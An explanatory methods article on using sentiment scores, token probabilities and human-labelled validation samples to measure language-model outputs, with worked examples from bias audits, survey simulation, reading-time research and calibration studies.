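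Sheng and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to classify regard, and it was right almost 80% of the time on a test set of just 30 sentences. Its labels are coarse, and *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation* (2020) points out that "XYZ worked as a nurse" and "XYZ worked as a doctor" both count as positive. A language model that described every woman as a nurse and every man as a doctor would therefore show no gap in regard between the two groups.

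The choice between the two measures can reverse the result of an audit. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) had three small models complete sentence openings taken from Wikipedia and collected in *BOLD* (2021). The table shows the results for one model, VaultGemma, which Google trained with a method that limits memorisation. Each figure is the percentage of texts about white people given a label minus the percentage of texts about Black people given the same label.

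| Label | Regard | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1.5 | −4.6 |
| Neutral | −0.4 | +2.4 |
| Negative | −1.1 | +2.2 |

The texts are more favourable to white people when scored for regard but to Black people when scored for sentiment. The paper's summary measure hides this because it averages the absolute values of the three gaps, giving 1.0 for regard and 3.1 for sentiment. The gaps are small enough that some could be due to chance, but they show why an audit should report the direction of each gap.

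Recent audits of larger models have found few consistent differences in sentiment. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini's texts had a median score of 0.14 for women and 0.11 for men, on a scale from −1 to 1. Baby boomers were the age group that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about most positively and Command R+ least positively.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, varied the person asking instead of the person described. They sent three models the same requests for advice in Spanish, signed with Chilean names that suggest high or low social status. Regard is less relevant here because the advice does not describe anyone, and a warmer tone may itself be a difference in treatment.

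Most of the differences were small, but GPT-4o mini's career advice was more positive for high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a high-status name would be more positive than one to a low-status name about 63% of the time. Qwen-2.5 showed the opposite pattern, with a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in sentiment. Career advice was one of nine subjects, and Abeliuk and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons across subjects, models and measures, so the result needs a repeat test on career advice alone.

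### What a model's tone says about the model

Developers also score the emotional tone of their models' transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was its first to assess model welfare. The company's later card for Claude Mythos Preview covers "apparent affect", the emotion a model seems to express, during training and in use. According to *Section 5*, an outside summary of that card, the model expressed more positive affect and slightly more negative affect than two earlier Claude models, so a single net score could have hidden the increase in negative affect.

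Sentiment scores are good evidence of how a model behaves, such as whether it will sound despairing to users, but much weaker evidence of anything like a feeling, because training shapes tone directly.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measures that influence by comparing base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. Base models don't reliably continue a conversation, so the researchers gave both versions the same beginning of a reply. They cut some beginnings after 20 tokens, to see whether the model would introduce negative emotion itself, and others at the first emotional expression, to see whether it would continue it. A judge model then scored only the new text. In Google's Gemma models, the further training increased the distress they expressed.

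The paper also lists words that were unusually common in Gemma's most frustrated answers to numerical questions. They include "struggling" and "frustrated", but also "itertools", a tool in the programming language Python. The frustrated answers may therefore have differed in how the model attempted the problem as well as in tone.

Training can also make a model sound content. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. If so, calm answers show mainly that the training worked. Distress that persists despite such training would be more informative, since it would at least identify situations where the training failed.

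Researchers can compare a text's tone with the model's internal activity. Anthropic has found "emotion vectors", patterns in that activity that correspond to particular emotions. In one test, as a user mentioned higher and higher doses, up to life-threatening ones, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. *Emotion Probes*, another outside summary, describes agreement between internal readings, behaviour and the model's own reports as modest evidence that they track something real. That assessment seems right, because the same training could have changed all three.

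### Checks for sentiment scores

**Positive baselines.** The 2025 audit reported positive median scores for every group, so a score of zero was below the usual level for those models. A text that scores 0.02 may be unusually negative for a model whose median is 0.14. A researcher can find a model's usual level by running the same prompt about a person with no stated group, and then subtract that score from the others.

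A model's positivity can also affect its summaries of other people's documents. The researcher can test for this by changing "profits rose 10%" to "profits fell 10%" in a document and checking whether the summary's sentiment score falls as much as the document's. The claim that summaries sharpen a report's sentiment came from the withdrawn paper on bloated disclosures, so it doesn't justify skipping this test.

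**Text length.** VADER adds up a text's word scores and converts the total S to a number between −1 and 1 as S / √(S² + 15). If every sentence adds 2 points, one sentence scores 0.46 and five score 0.93. Tenorio and colleagues counted texts scoring 0.5 or more as positive, so by their rule the one-sentence text would be neutral and the five-sentence text positive, even though every sentence is equally positive. Their texts were limited to 50 tokens, but the effect could be large in a study of longer answers. The remedy is to score each sentence separately, average the results, and check whether the average still rises with length.

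The topic of a text can affect its sentiment score. One of the openings in BOLD introduces criticism of anarchism, and any sensible completion will sound negative. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) adjusts for this by also scoring the original Wikipedia sentence and subtracting its negative regard from that of the model's version. The difference measures how far the model departs from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia itself describes a group unfairly and the model copies it, the difference will be zero, so researchers should also report the unadjusted scores.

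A sentiment scorer may rate a text differently depending on which group it mentions. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, tests this with template sentences that are the same for every group. It found moderate bias in a sentiment classifier, weak bias in a regard classifier and none in a toxicity classifier. Researchers can run the same check by swapping the names or groups in a sample of the texts they are studying and scoring them again.

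A judge model may also favour text that resembles its own. Abeliuk and colleagues used judges from different companies than the models they tested, and removed identifying details from the answers first. They also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of 198 answers and found correlations of 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. All 198 answers came from GPT-4o mini, so the check does not show whether the judges treated the other two models' answers the same way.

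A fuller check is to have two models, A and B, score each other's texts as well as their own. Suppose A gives its own texts an average of 0.6 and B's texts 0.4, while B gives both sets 0.5. A favours its own texts by 0.2 more than B does, but the researcher needs human ratings of texts from both models to tell which model's scores are wrong.

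## Reading token probabilities

Token probabilities cover what a model could have written as well as what it wrote, while word counts and sentiment scores use only the written text. When a model rates a speech 3 out of 5, the probabilities show whether a 4 was nearly as likely or had almost no chance. Researchers use this information to simulate survey answers, make scores more precise, predict how long people take to read a word, and estimate whether an answer is right.

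### Survey answers from the first token

Suppose a survey asks how worried people are about climate change, with options from A ("very") to D ("not at all"). To simulate the answers, a researcher gives the question to a model and looks up the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply. These first-token probabilities might be 0.24 for A, 0.12 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.01 for D, with the other 0.60 spread over tokens such as "Sure" and "As". The researcher drops the other tokens and divides each letter's probability by 0.40, the total for the four letters. This gives an opinion distribution of 60%, 30%, 7.5% and 2.5%, which the researcher can compare with the shares of real people who chose each option.

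The method needs only one request to get the whole distribution, but in this example it ignores the 60% of replies that start with "Sure" or another word. If all of those replies go on to choose C, the model actually chooses C 63% of the time. A letter can also mislead, because a reply that starts with the token "A" may continue "A possible answer could be C", as Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*.

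Two studies from 2024 measured how often the first token and the written answer disagree. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 opinion questions on public issues, with the options in ten different orders. For Meta's Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals explain many of the mismatches, but many others had nothing to do with refusals. The smallest Llama 2 declined to answer up to 51.4% of the questions, and the first-token method can record a refusal as an opinion.

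The format of the prompt also mattered. When it contained an example ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time. When it included an instruction to start with a single letter, C ranked highest 32% of the time.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found similar mismatches on the MMLU exam questions, where the first-token method made some models look much less capable than they were:

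| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the letter came after the first token. Reading the third token instead helped a little, but the written answers still changed less when the researchers reordered the options. In both studies, most models' written answers depended less on option order. On the opinion questions, refusals may account for some of this consistency, because a model that declines a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent.

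### Fixing the position, and checking it

One remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", so that a letter is the natural next token. Cappelletti and colleagues tried this with eight models on 14 benchmarks, and every model's average accuracy rose, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%.

Newer models still need such a check. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that quotes an exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asks how many out of 100 readers who see only a short note about the passage will answer the question correctly, and permits only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as the forecast. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B was usually about to answer the exam question first. Its most probable token was one of the four letters in 118 of 120 cases, and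 the five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

Dividing by that tiny total still produces a normal-looking distribution. Guo and colleagues tested whether the resulting forecasts were higher for questions that a reader then answered correctly. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the chance that a correctly answered question got a higher forecast than an incorrectly answered one was 0.49, no better than guessing. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it to 0.62. The phrase made the model answer the right question, but its forecasts were still slightly less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%.

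Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before using them. If the median total is below 0.5, the model is usually more likely to write something other than one of the options. The researcher should also look at the most probable token, let the model continue from there, and confirm that each option starts with a different token. Some models, for example, put a space token before a number, so every number would start with the same token and get the same score.

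### Comparison with real surveys

Even a correct reading of the first token may be a poor estimate of public opinion. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 million answers to four American and German surveys with ten open-weight models. They gave each model a description of a real respondent and compared eight ways of getting an answer. In the first-token method, they added up the probabilities of tokens that stood for the same option, such as "Don" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. In another method, the "verbalized distribution", the model wrote a percentage for every option.

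For the three election surveys, error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If a model gives 60%, 30% and 10% where people gave 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance is (20 + 10 + 10) / 2, or 20 points. Compared with first-token probabilities, written percentages reduced the distance by 22 points for the 2017 German election and by 30 points for the 2025 one. For the 2016 American election, the reduction was only 3 points and not statistically significant. The German surveys had nine or ten options and a German prompt, while the American one had three options and an English prompt, so we can't tell from this study which difference mattered.

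First-token answers were also less stable. Ahnert and colleagues changed the labels and order of the options and measured agreement between the answers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Among models with at least 32 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they restricted the model to writing one valid option. They advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey answers.

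The main weakness of first-token distributions is that they are too concentrated. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three models with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. It used entropy to measure how evenly answers were spread over the options, with 0 meaning that everyone gave the same answer. Entropy averaged 0.77 for people, between 0.83 and 0.87 for the percentages the models wrote, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities. Written percentages and token probabilities identified the most popular answer about equally well, so the advantage of written percentages came from their spread.

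Written percentages can also match people's opinions for the wrong reason. When OLMo-3.1-32B was not told to represent any country, its percentages came closer to opinion in Mongolia than in almost any other country, although its training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. They matched because both were close to an even split.

The answer with the highest written percentage also differed from the model's most probable answer on 37% of the questions. Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions. Suppose the token probabilities for three options are 90%, 10% and 0%, and the written percentages are 30%, 45% and 25%. With a weight of 0.3 on the token probabilities and 0.7 on the written percentages, the mixture is 48%, 34.5% and 17.5%. The first option now leads, as it does in the token probabilities, but the other two keep a realistic share. Across six models and three sets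 of survey questions, mixing raised agreement with the model's most probable answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but also increased the distance from human opinion from 28.8 to 33.8 points.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the study. A researcher estimating public opinion should use the written percentages, which are closer to it, but one studying the answers users receive needs the model's actual answers. The mixture doesn't exactly describe either public opinion or those answers. Stable answers can also be inaccurate. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models gave nearly the same distribution on every run of a security survey, but that it differed systematically from the distribution of human answers.

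### Weighted scores

Token probabilities have been more useful for scoring texts. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate the emotional intensity of a speech from 1 to 5, and the probabilities are 0.5 for 3, 0.4 for 4 and 0.1 for 5. Greedy decoding returns 3. The probability-weighted mean is

0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.6

A second speech with a probability of 0.9 for 3 and 0.1 for 2 would also get a 3 from greedy decoding, but its weighted mean is 2.9. The weighted mean distinguishes two speeches that get the same score from greedy decoding. If some probability falls on tokens that aren't scores, the researcher divides the weighted sum by the total probability of the scores.

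*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three constructs from political science: fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. People had compared pairs of texts and chosen the one that showed more of the construct. Licht and colleagues turned those choices into a reference score for each text with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chatbots from votes.

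The language models used scales from 1 to 9 unevenly. Llama 3.3 70B gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8, although the human scores had no such gap. This bunching matters to a researcher who wants to know how much more negative one advertisement is than another. Weighted means improved the results in most cases and usually did better than having the model compare pairs of texts. The table shows rank correlations with the human scores. Both Qwen methods included five worked examples in the prompt. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model, on the human comparisons.

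| Method | Immigration fear | Negative advertising | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, pairs | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, weighted mean | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, 1,000 training pairs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 training pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, all training pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Scoring also requires far fewer judgments than comparing pairs. The 334 survey answers need one rating each, whereas the human data contain 6,489 comparisons of them. If a researcher already has a few thousand human comparisons, fine-tuning a small model on them works at least as well as scoring, and clearly better for grandstanding.

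Weighting cannot help when nearly all the probability is on one score. Llama 3.3 70B put so much probability on one score that its weighted means bunched almost as much as its single scores. Without worked examples, it ranked the advertisements nearly as well as Qwen did, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. But its typical error was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13), which a rank correlation alone would not show.

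In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) used the same idea to rank 96,800 journal articles from the UK's national research assessment. GPT-4o-mini read each title and abstract and gave one to four stars. The assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so they compared the model's scores with the average for the department that submitted each article. In 24 of 34 fields, which contain 98% of the articles, probability-weighted means correlated slightly more closely with these averages than scores from the usual method, in which the model discusses the article before scoring it.

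For one article, the probabilities were 99.7% for three stars, 0.3% for two and 0.005% for four, giving a weighted mean of 2.997. Small differences between weighted means can be noise. When Thelwall and Yang sent another article to the model five times, three stars had a probability of 82% on some runs and 92% on others, so the weighted mean moved between 3.18 and 3.08. They recommend averaging five runs.

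They also asked the model to write a percentage for each score, which worked badly. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies were the same list (10%, 20%, 40% and 30%), even though the model gave those articles three stars more than 90% of the time when it had to choose one score. Written percentages were the better method for surveys, probably because a model can learn from its training data how the members of a group disagree. It has no such knowledge about an unfamiliar article and may use a standard pattern instead. Concentrated probabilities also do less harm when scoring articles, because the aim is to rank them rather than to reproduce a spread of opinion.

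### Surprisal and reading time

The first two uses need only the probabilities of a few possible answers. Psychologists who study reading need the probability of every word in a human-written text. According to surprisal theory, people take longer to process words with high surprisal, which are hard to predict from the words before them. If the model splits a word into two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the researcher adds their surprisals, 1.61 and 0.69, to get 2.30. Averaging the surprisals would make the result depend on how the model splits the word.

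To test how well a language model's surprisal predicts reading times, researchers first predict those times from simple features, such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. They then add surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. Early studies found that the better a model was at predicting the next word, the better its surprisals fitted reading times.

Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*. In each of three model families, the smallest model improved predictions of reading times most, and the improvement shrank with each step up in size. They tested 17 models with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, using data from 181 people who read ten stories and 10 people whose eyes a camera tracked as they read 67 newspaper editorials.

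Oh and Schuler found that predictions from larger models underestimated reading times for names, nouns and adjectives more than predictions from smaller models did. The regressions offset this by overestimating the times for words such as "and" and "would". They attribute this pattern to the models' tendency to memorise sequences during training. For example, a reader slows down at the name of an obscure minister, but a model trained on thousands of articles about the ministry may assign the name a high probability.

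*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the possibility that larger models fit reading times worse because they saw the test passages during training. They still fitted worse when the researchers filtered those passages out of the training data. Memorisation of rare words can't explain every case either. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), models whose memory of earlier words faded got better at predicting text and worse at predicting reading times. If memorising rare words were the cause, these models would have underestimated the reading times for those words, but they did not.

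Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading times mostly reflect simple word statistics, such as bigram probability (the chance of a word given only the word before it). The eyes stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds on average, and the brain has to plan the next eye movement before it has fully combined the word with the earlier text. Predictions based on the last few words may therefore be the only ones ready in time.

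In reading data from 470 people, surprisals based on single-word frequencies or bigrams had the highest correlations with reading time, and the correlations fell as the sequences got longer. Michaelov and Levy then tested saved versions of ten models from different points in their training. The models' surprisal generally fitted reading times best early in training, when it most resembled these simple statistics, and the fit worsened as the models learned more complex patterns. The resemblance may explain the fit, but anything else that peaks early in training would show the same correlation.

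The results for Chinese are more complicated. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models from scratch on the same Chinese text and tested them on three kinds of reading material. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time readers spent on each word. The rows cannot be compared with one another because the improvement also depends on the amount of reading data.

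| Material | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel and worse on the encyclopaedia-style passages. Similarity to simple word statistics helps explain the results for the news reports and the encyclopaedia-style passages but not for the novel. Genre may explain the difference, since a detective story has fewer facts to memorise, but the readers and the amount of text also differed. The largest of these models is also tiny by current standards, and even larger models might do worse on the novel.

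*The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) reports that surprisal no longer predicts reading times when people reread a passage and the model's input already contains it. The model's surprisals for the second reading drop to nearly zero because it can copy the passage word for word, which few people could do. A psychologist should therefore give the model no more context than the reader had. They should also compare several model sizes on the material being studied, starting with small ones.

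### Probability as confidence

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the answer's length as well as the model's confidence. If every token has a log probability of −0.5, a 4-token answer scores −2 and a 12-token answer scores −6, which correspond to probabilities of about 13.5% and 0.25%. The short answer comes out about 55 times as likely, even though every token in both answers has the same probability.

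Dividing the total log probability by the number of tokens, known as length normalisation, gives both answers −0.5. However, predictable filler raises this mean. If the model adds eight tokens of stock phrasing to the 4-token answer, each with a log probability of −0.05, the total falls from −2 to −2.4 but the mean rises from −0.5 to −0.2. The answer now looks more confident, although the filler has no bearing on whether it is correct.

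Neither method handles different wordings of the same answer. Suppose someone asks when a museum opened, and a model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Sum of log probabilities | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1901" | 2 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.60 |
| "1894" | 2 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| "In 1894" | 3 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.54 |
| "It opened in 1894" | 5 | 0.15 | −1.90 | −0.38 |

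The answer 1901 has the highest sum, but "It opened in 1894" has the highest mean, mostly because "opened" and "in" are easy to predict. The probabilities of the three wordings of 1894 add up to 0.60, twice the probability of 1901. Guo and colleagues cite Holtzman and others (2021), who called this problem surface form competition.

Sums are suitable for comparing fixed options of similar length. Means are better for answers of different lengths, provided the researcher removes stock phrases first. To measure how sure the model is of a fact, the researcher has to combine the probabilities of different wordings of it. Repeated sampling does this without requiring a list of every way to write a date such as 1894.

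Another approach avoids the problem by showing the model its own answer and reading the probability that the next token is "True". Guo and colleagues found that this can fail in the same way as first-token survey answers. The lm-polygraph library offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and reads the probability of "True", but Qwen3 models would have answered with a letter. On 500 trivia questions, the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one was 0.47. Comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the same position, instead of using "True" alone, raised it to 0.86. On exam questions, the same change raised it only from 0.50 to 0.66.

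The total probability of the options is therefore only a warning sign. It was tiny in both tests, but comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" was informative in the trivia test, while the comparison in the forecasting test was not. The only way to distinguish the two cases was to check the results against correct answers.

For longer answers, researchers can measure how certain the model was of each token in its reasoning. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one such measure for Qwen3-8B ranked correct attempts above incorrect attempts at the same question 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A related statistic for comparisons between questions was 0.76. Token certainty therefore seems better at showing which questions are hard for a model than at picking its best attempt at one of them.

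### What post-training changes

A confidence measure can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can worsen calibration by concentrating probability on one option. Suppose a base model gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. If post-training raises the probability to 0.99 without changing the answers, the model becomes overconfident by 19 percentage points.

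*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives an example of this sharpening on school mathematics problems. After post-training, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995, while the twentieth most likely had a probability of about 3 in 10 million. When the researchers forced the model to begin with one of the less likely tokens, it still solved almost as many problems. The base model spread its probability more evenly across first tokens, and its success rate fell as the first token became less likely.

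In the base model, the probability of the opening carried some information about success, and post-training removed most of that information. But these openings are only the first words of worked solutions, and a solution that starts with "Let's" may be as good as one that starts with "To". The result shows that post-training can concentrate a model's probability on a particular style, but it doesn't measure how overconfident the model became about its final answers.

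Poor calibration can come from the measurement method as well as from overconfidence. The usual method reads probabilities before the model has begun to answer. When Cappelletti and colleagues fixed the start of the reply, calibration improved for all eight models, all of which had been post-trained. A post-trained model's token probabilities can also accurately predict its own output. In Thelwall and Yang's study, they closely matched how often GPT-4o-mini gave each score on other runs. A probability of 0.9 for three stars was thus a good estimate of how often the model would give that score again, but not necessarily of how likely the score was to be right.

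Once a reasoning model's trace has concluded that the answer is B, the probability of B as the next token will usually be close to 1, even if another run would have concluded C. The probability then measures how clearly the trace settled on an answer. To measure the model's overall confidence, a researcher has to repeat the whole run, including the reasoning.

### Which services show log probabilities

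Researchers with the hardware to run an open-weight model can read every token's probability. Commercial services are more restrictive, and access varies by model. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported using log probabilities from three commercially hosted models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025, so this isn't evidence that the company's newest models offer the same access.

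*MORABLES* (2025) found no access to token probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. Dong's guide from the same year uses log probabilities from Gemini, so a list of which models provide them goes out of date quickly. The safest course is to send a test request to the exact model version before designing a study around its probabilities.

Even services that provide token probabilities may return them for only the most likely tokens, 20 in the case of GPT-4o. When Licht and colleagues used it to rate texts from 1 to 9, at least one of the nine scores was missing for more than 90% of the texts. A missing score hardly affects a weighted mean, because it can't be more likely than the last token on the list. If that token has a probability of 0.0001, a missing 9 could raise a mean of 3.6 by only about 0.0005. But if every permitted option is missing, the model is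 probably about to write something else, and the researcher has no usable probabilities.

### What sampling can replace

A researcher without access to token probabilities can ask for one answer many times and count the results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) built its survey distributions this way, from five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. With only five answers, each option's share can only be a multiple of 20%. A temperature below 1 also favours the most likely option. At 0.7, the probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 from the speech example become about 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the average score drops from 3.6 to 3.5. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this shift and so estimates the model's own probabilities.

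Averaging repeated scores estimates the weighted mean. In the speech example, the standard error is 0.30 with five draws, 0.12 with 30 and 0.07 with 100. These errors are small enough to distinguish a 3 from a 4, but ranking thousands of similar texts would require a very large number of draws.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes having the model write 30 answers in a single reply, which takes less compute. However, those answers are not independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. Having the model write percentages takes even less compute, but the survey and article studies show that these can differ greatly from the answers the model would give.

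Sampling can't realistically replace log probabilities for measuring surprisal. A word with a probability of 0.001 would appear about once in 1,000 draws, and the researcher would have to repeat the sampling at every position in the text. A service that reports probabilities only for the tokens its model generates doesn't help either, because the model didn't write the text that people read in these experiments. Researchers who study reading therefore need open-weight models. Small models often fit reading times best, so these researchers rarely need expensive hardware.

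## Checking against human labels and correcting the analysis

Researchers usually find out how often a proxy is wrong by comparing it with human labels on some of the texts. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined how researchers do this. They searched eight leading journals for papers that prompted a language model to produce a number or category for a social concept, such as sentiment or ideology. Three sociology journals had none. The other five published 2,143 papers between 2022 and September 2025, of which 27 qualified. Those 27 papers included 50 measurement tasks.

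| What the researchers did | Tasks, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Named the concept in a word or short phrase, without defining it | 29 |
| Compared the results with an accepted measure of the same concept | 39 |
| Used human labels or survey answers as that measure | 30 |
| Used another computer method as that measure | 16 |
| Reported only one kind of evidence for validity | 28 |
| Reported no validation | 8 |

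Five of the eight unvalidated tasks produced data for a paper's main study. One paper used a model to label news headlines for four concepts and checked only the labels for the concept most central to its research question.

Many of the comparisons were weak. For six tasks, the researchers didn't report how well their human coders agreed with one another. For eight, they compared the model with an off-the-shelf program such as LIWC, and for six of those they hadn't checked the program on the task either. One study had human labels for only 50 of its 68,000 posts. Fifty labels would give about the same precision for 5,000 posts, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels. If one post in twenty is in the category of interest, a sample of 50 will contain only two or three examples on average.

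The 27 papers are a complete count for these journals, but 13 come from *PNAS*, so the percentages may not hold for social science in general.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The labelled texts should be a random sample of the texts in the study. If the researcher picks texts that are short or easy to judge, the proxy will look more accurate than it is. The texts don't all need the same chance of selection. A researcher worried about long reports can make them twice as likely to be selected, as long as the analysis accounts for the different probabilities.

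Desai and colleagues recommend writing a codebook, training the coders, collecting several labels per text, and discussing disagreements to refine the concept. The coders should also work without seeing the model's label or knowing what happened later. Someone who knows that a company later collapsed may find pessimism in its report that an ordinary reader would miss, which is a human version of look-ahead leakage.

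For nine tasks in the audit, researchers adjusted their prompts by trial and error against gold labels. This is reasonable, but the final check then needs fresh labels, because a prompt chosen for its results on one set of texts usually does worse on another.

Before comparing the coders with the model, the researcher should compare them with each other. Percentage agreement is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two coders each call 10% of reports pessimistic and agree on 90% of all reports. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

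kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. If half the reports were pessimistic, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A model that never used the label "pessimistic" would agree with each coder 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

If the human coders disagree a lot, the definition probably needs more work before anyone tests the model. Once they agree well enough, the researcher compares the model's output with their labels overall, then within each subgroup and band of text length. Length bands are especially important for word counts, summed probabilities and some sentiment scores, which can change with text length even when the construct being measured stays the same.

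### Why high accuracy is not enough

Suppose 20% of short reports and 30% of long reports are pessimistic, and a model labels them all. Its sensitivity, the share of pessimistic reports that it labels pessimistic, is 0.8. Its specificity, the share of other reports that it correctly labels as not pessimistic, is 0.9. The measured rate is

true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

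For short reports this is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. The third row of the table shows the result if specificity falls to 0.8 for long reports, which could happen because a longer text has more passages that the model can mistake for pessimism.

| | Short reports | Long reports | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Measured, same specificity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Measured, lower specificity for long reports | 24% | 38% | 14 |

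When the error rates are the same in both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. A researcher who found a 7-point gap would still have the direction right. Unequal error rates can exaggerate a gap or create one. If 20% of the reports in each group were pessimistic, the model in the third row would measure 24% in one group and 32% in the other. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* similarly distinguishes noise, which weakens relationships, from an imbalance of false positives and false negatives, which biases results in one direction.

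The model in the third row correctly classifies 88% of short reports and 80% of long ones. Its overall accuracy of about 84% does not reveal that the model exaggerates the gap, and a small validation sample might not either. With 50 labelled reports per group, the standard error of the difference in specificity is about 8 points, nearly as large as the 10-point difference itself. With 250 per group, it is about 4 points.

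For the same reason, good average results elsewhere can't replace a check within the study. In research supported by OpenAI, Asirvatham and colleagues tested GPT on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labelled. They found that GPT was generally indistinguishable from human raters and that prompt wording made little difference. These results are a good reason to try a language model as a measuring tool, but they don't show whether its errors in a new study will be related to the variable of interest.

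Ludwig and colleagues found that a researcher's choice of model and prompt could reverse the sign of a result. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral, using nine prompts each, and related the labels to share returns. For returns over ten days, the coefficient on a positive label ranged from −1.58 at the 5th percentile of the combinations of model and prompt to 1.19 at the 95th. The regressions also included the model's rating of how big the news was, so the coefficient isn't the label's whole effect.

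### Estimating the error and subtracting it

The remedy is to use the proxy on every text, use gold labels on a random sample to estimate its average error, and subtract that error. For a mean, the formula is

corrected mean = average proxy over all N texts − average of (proxy − gold label) over the n labelled texts

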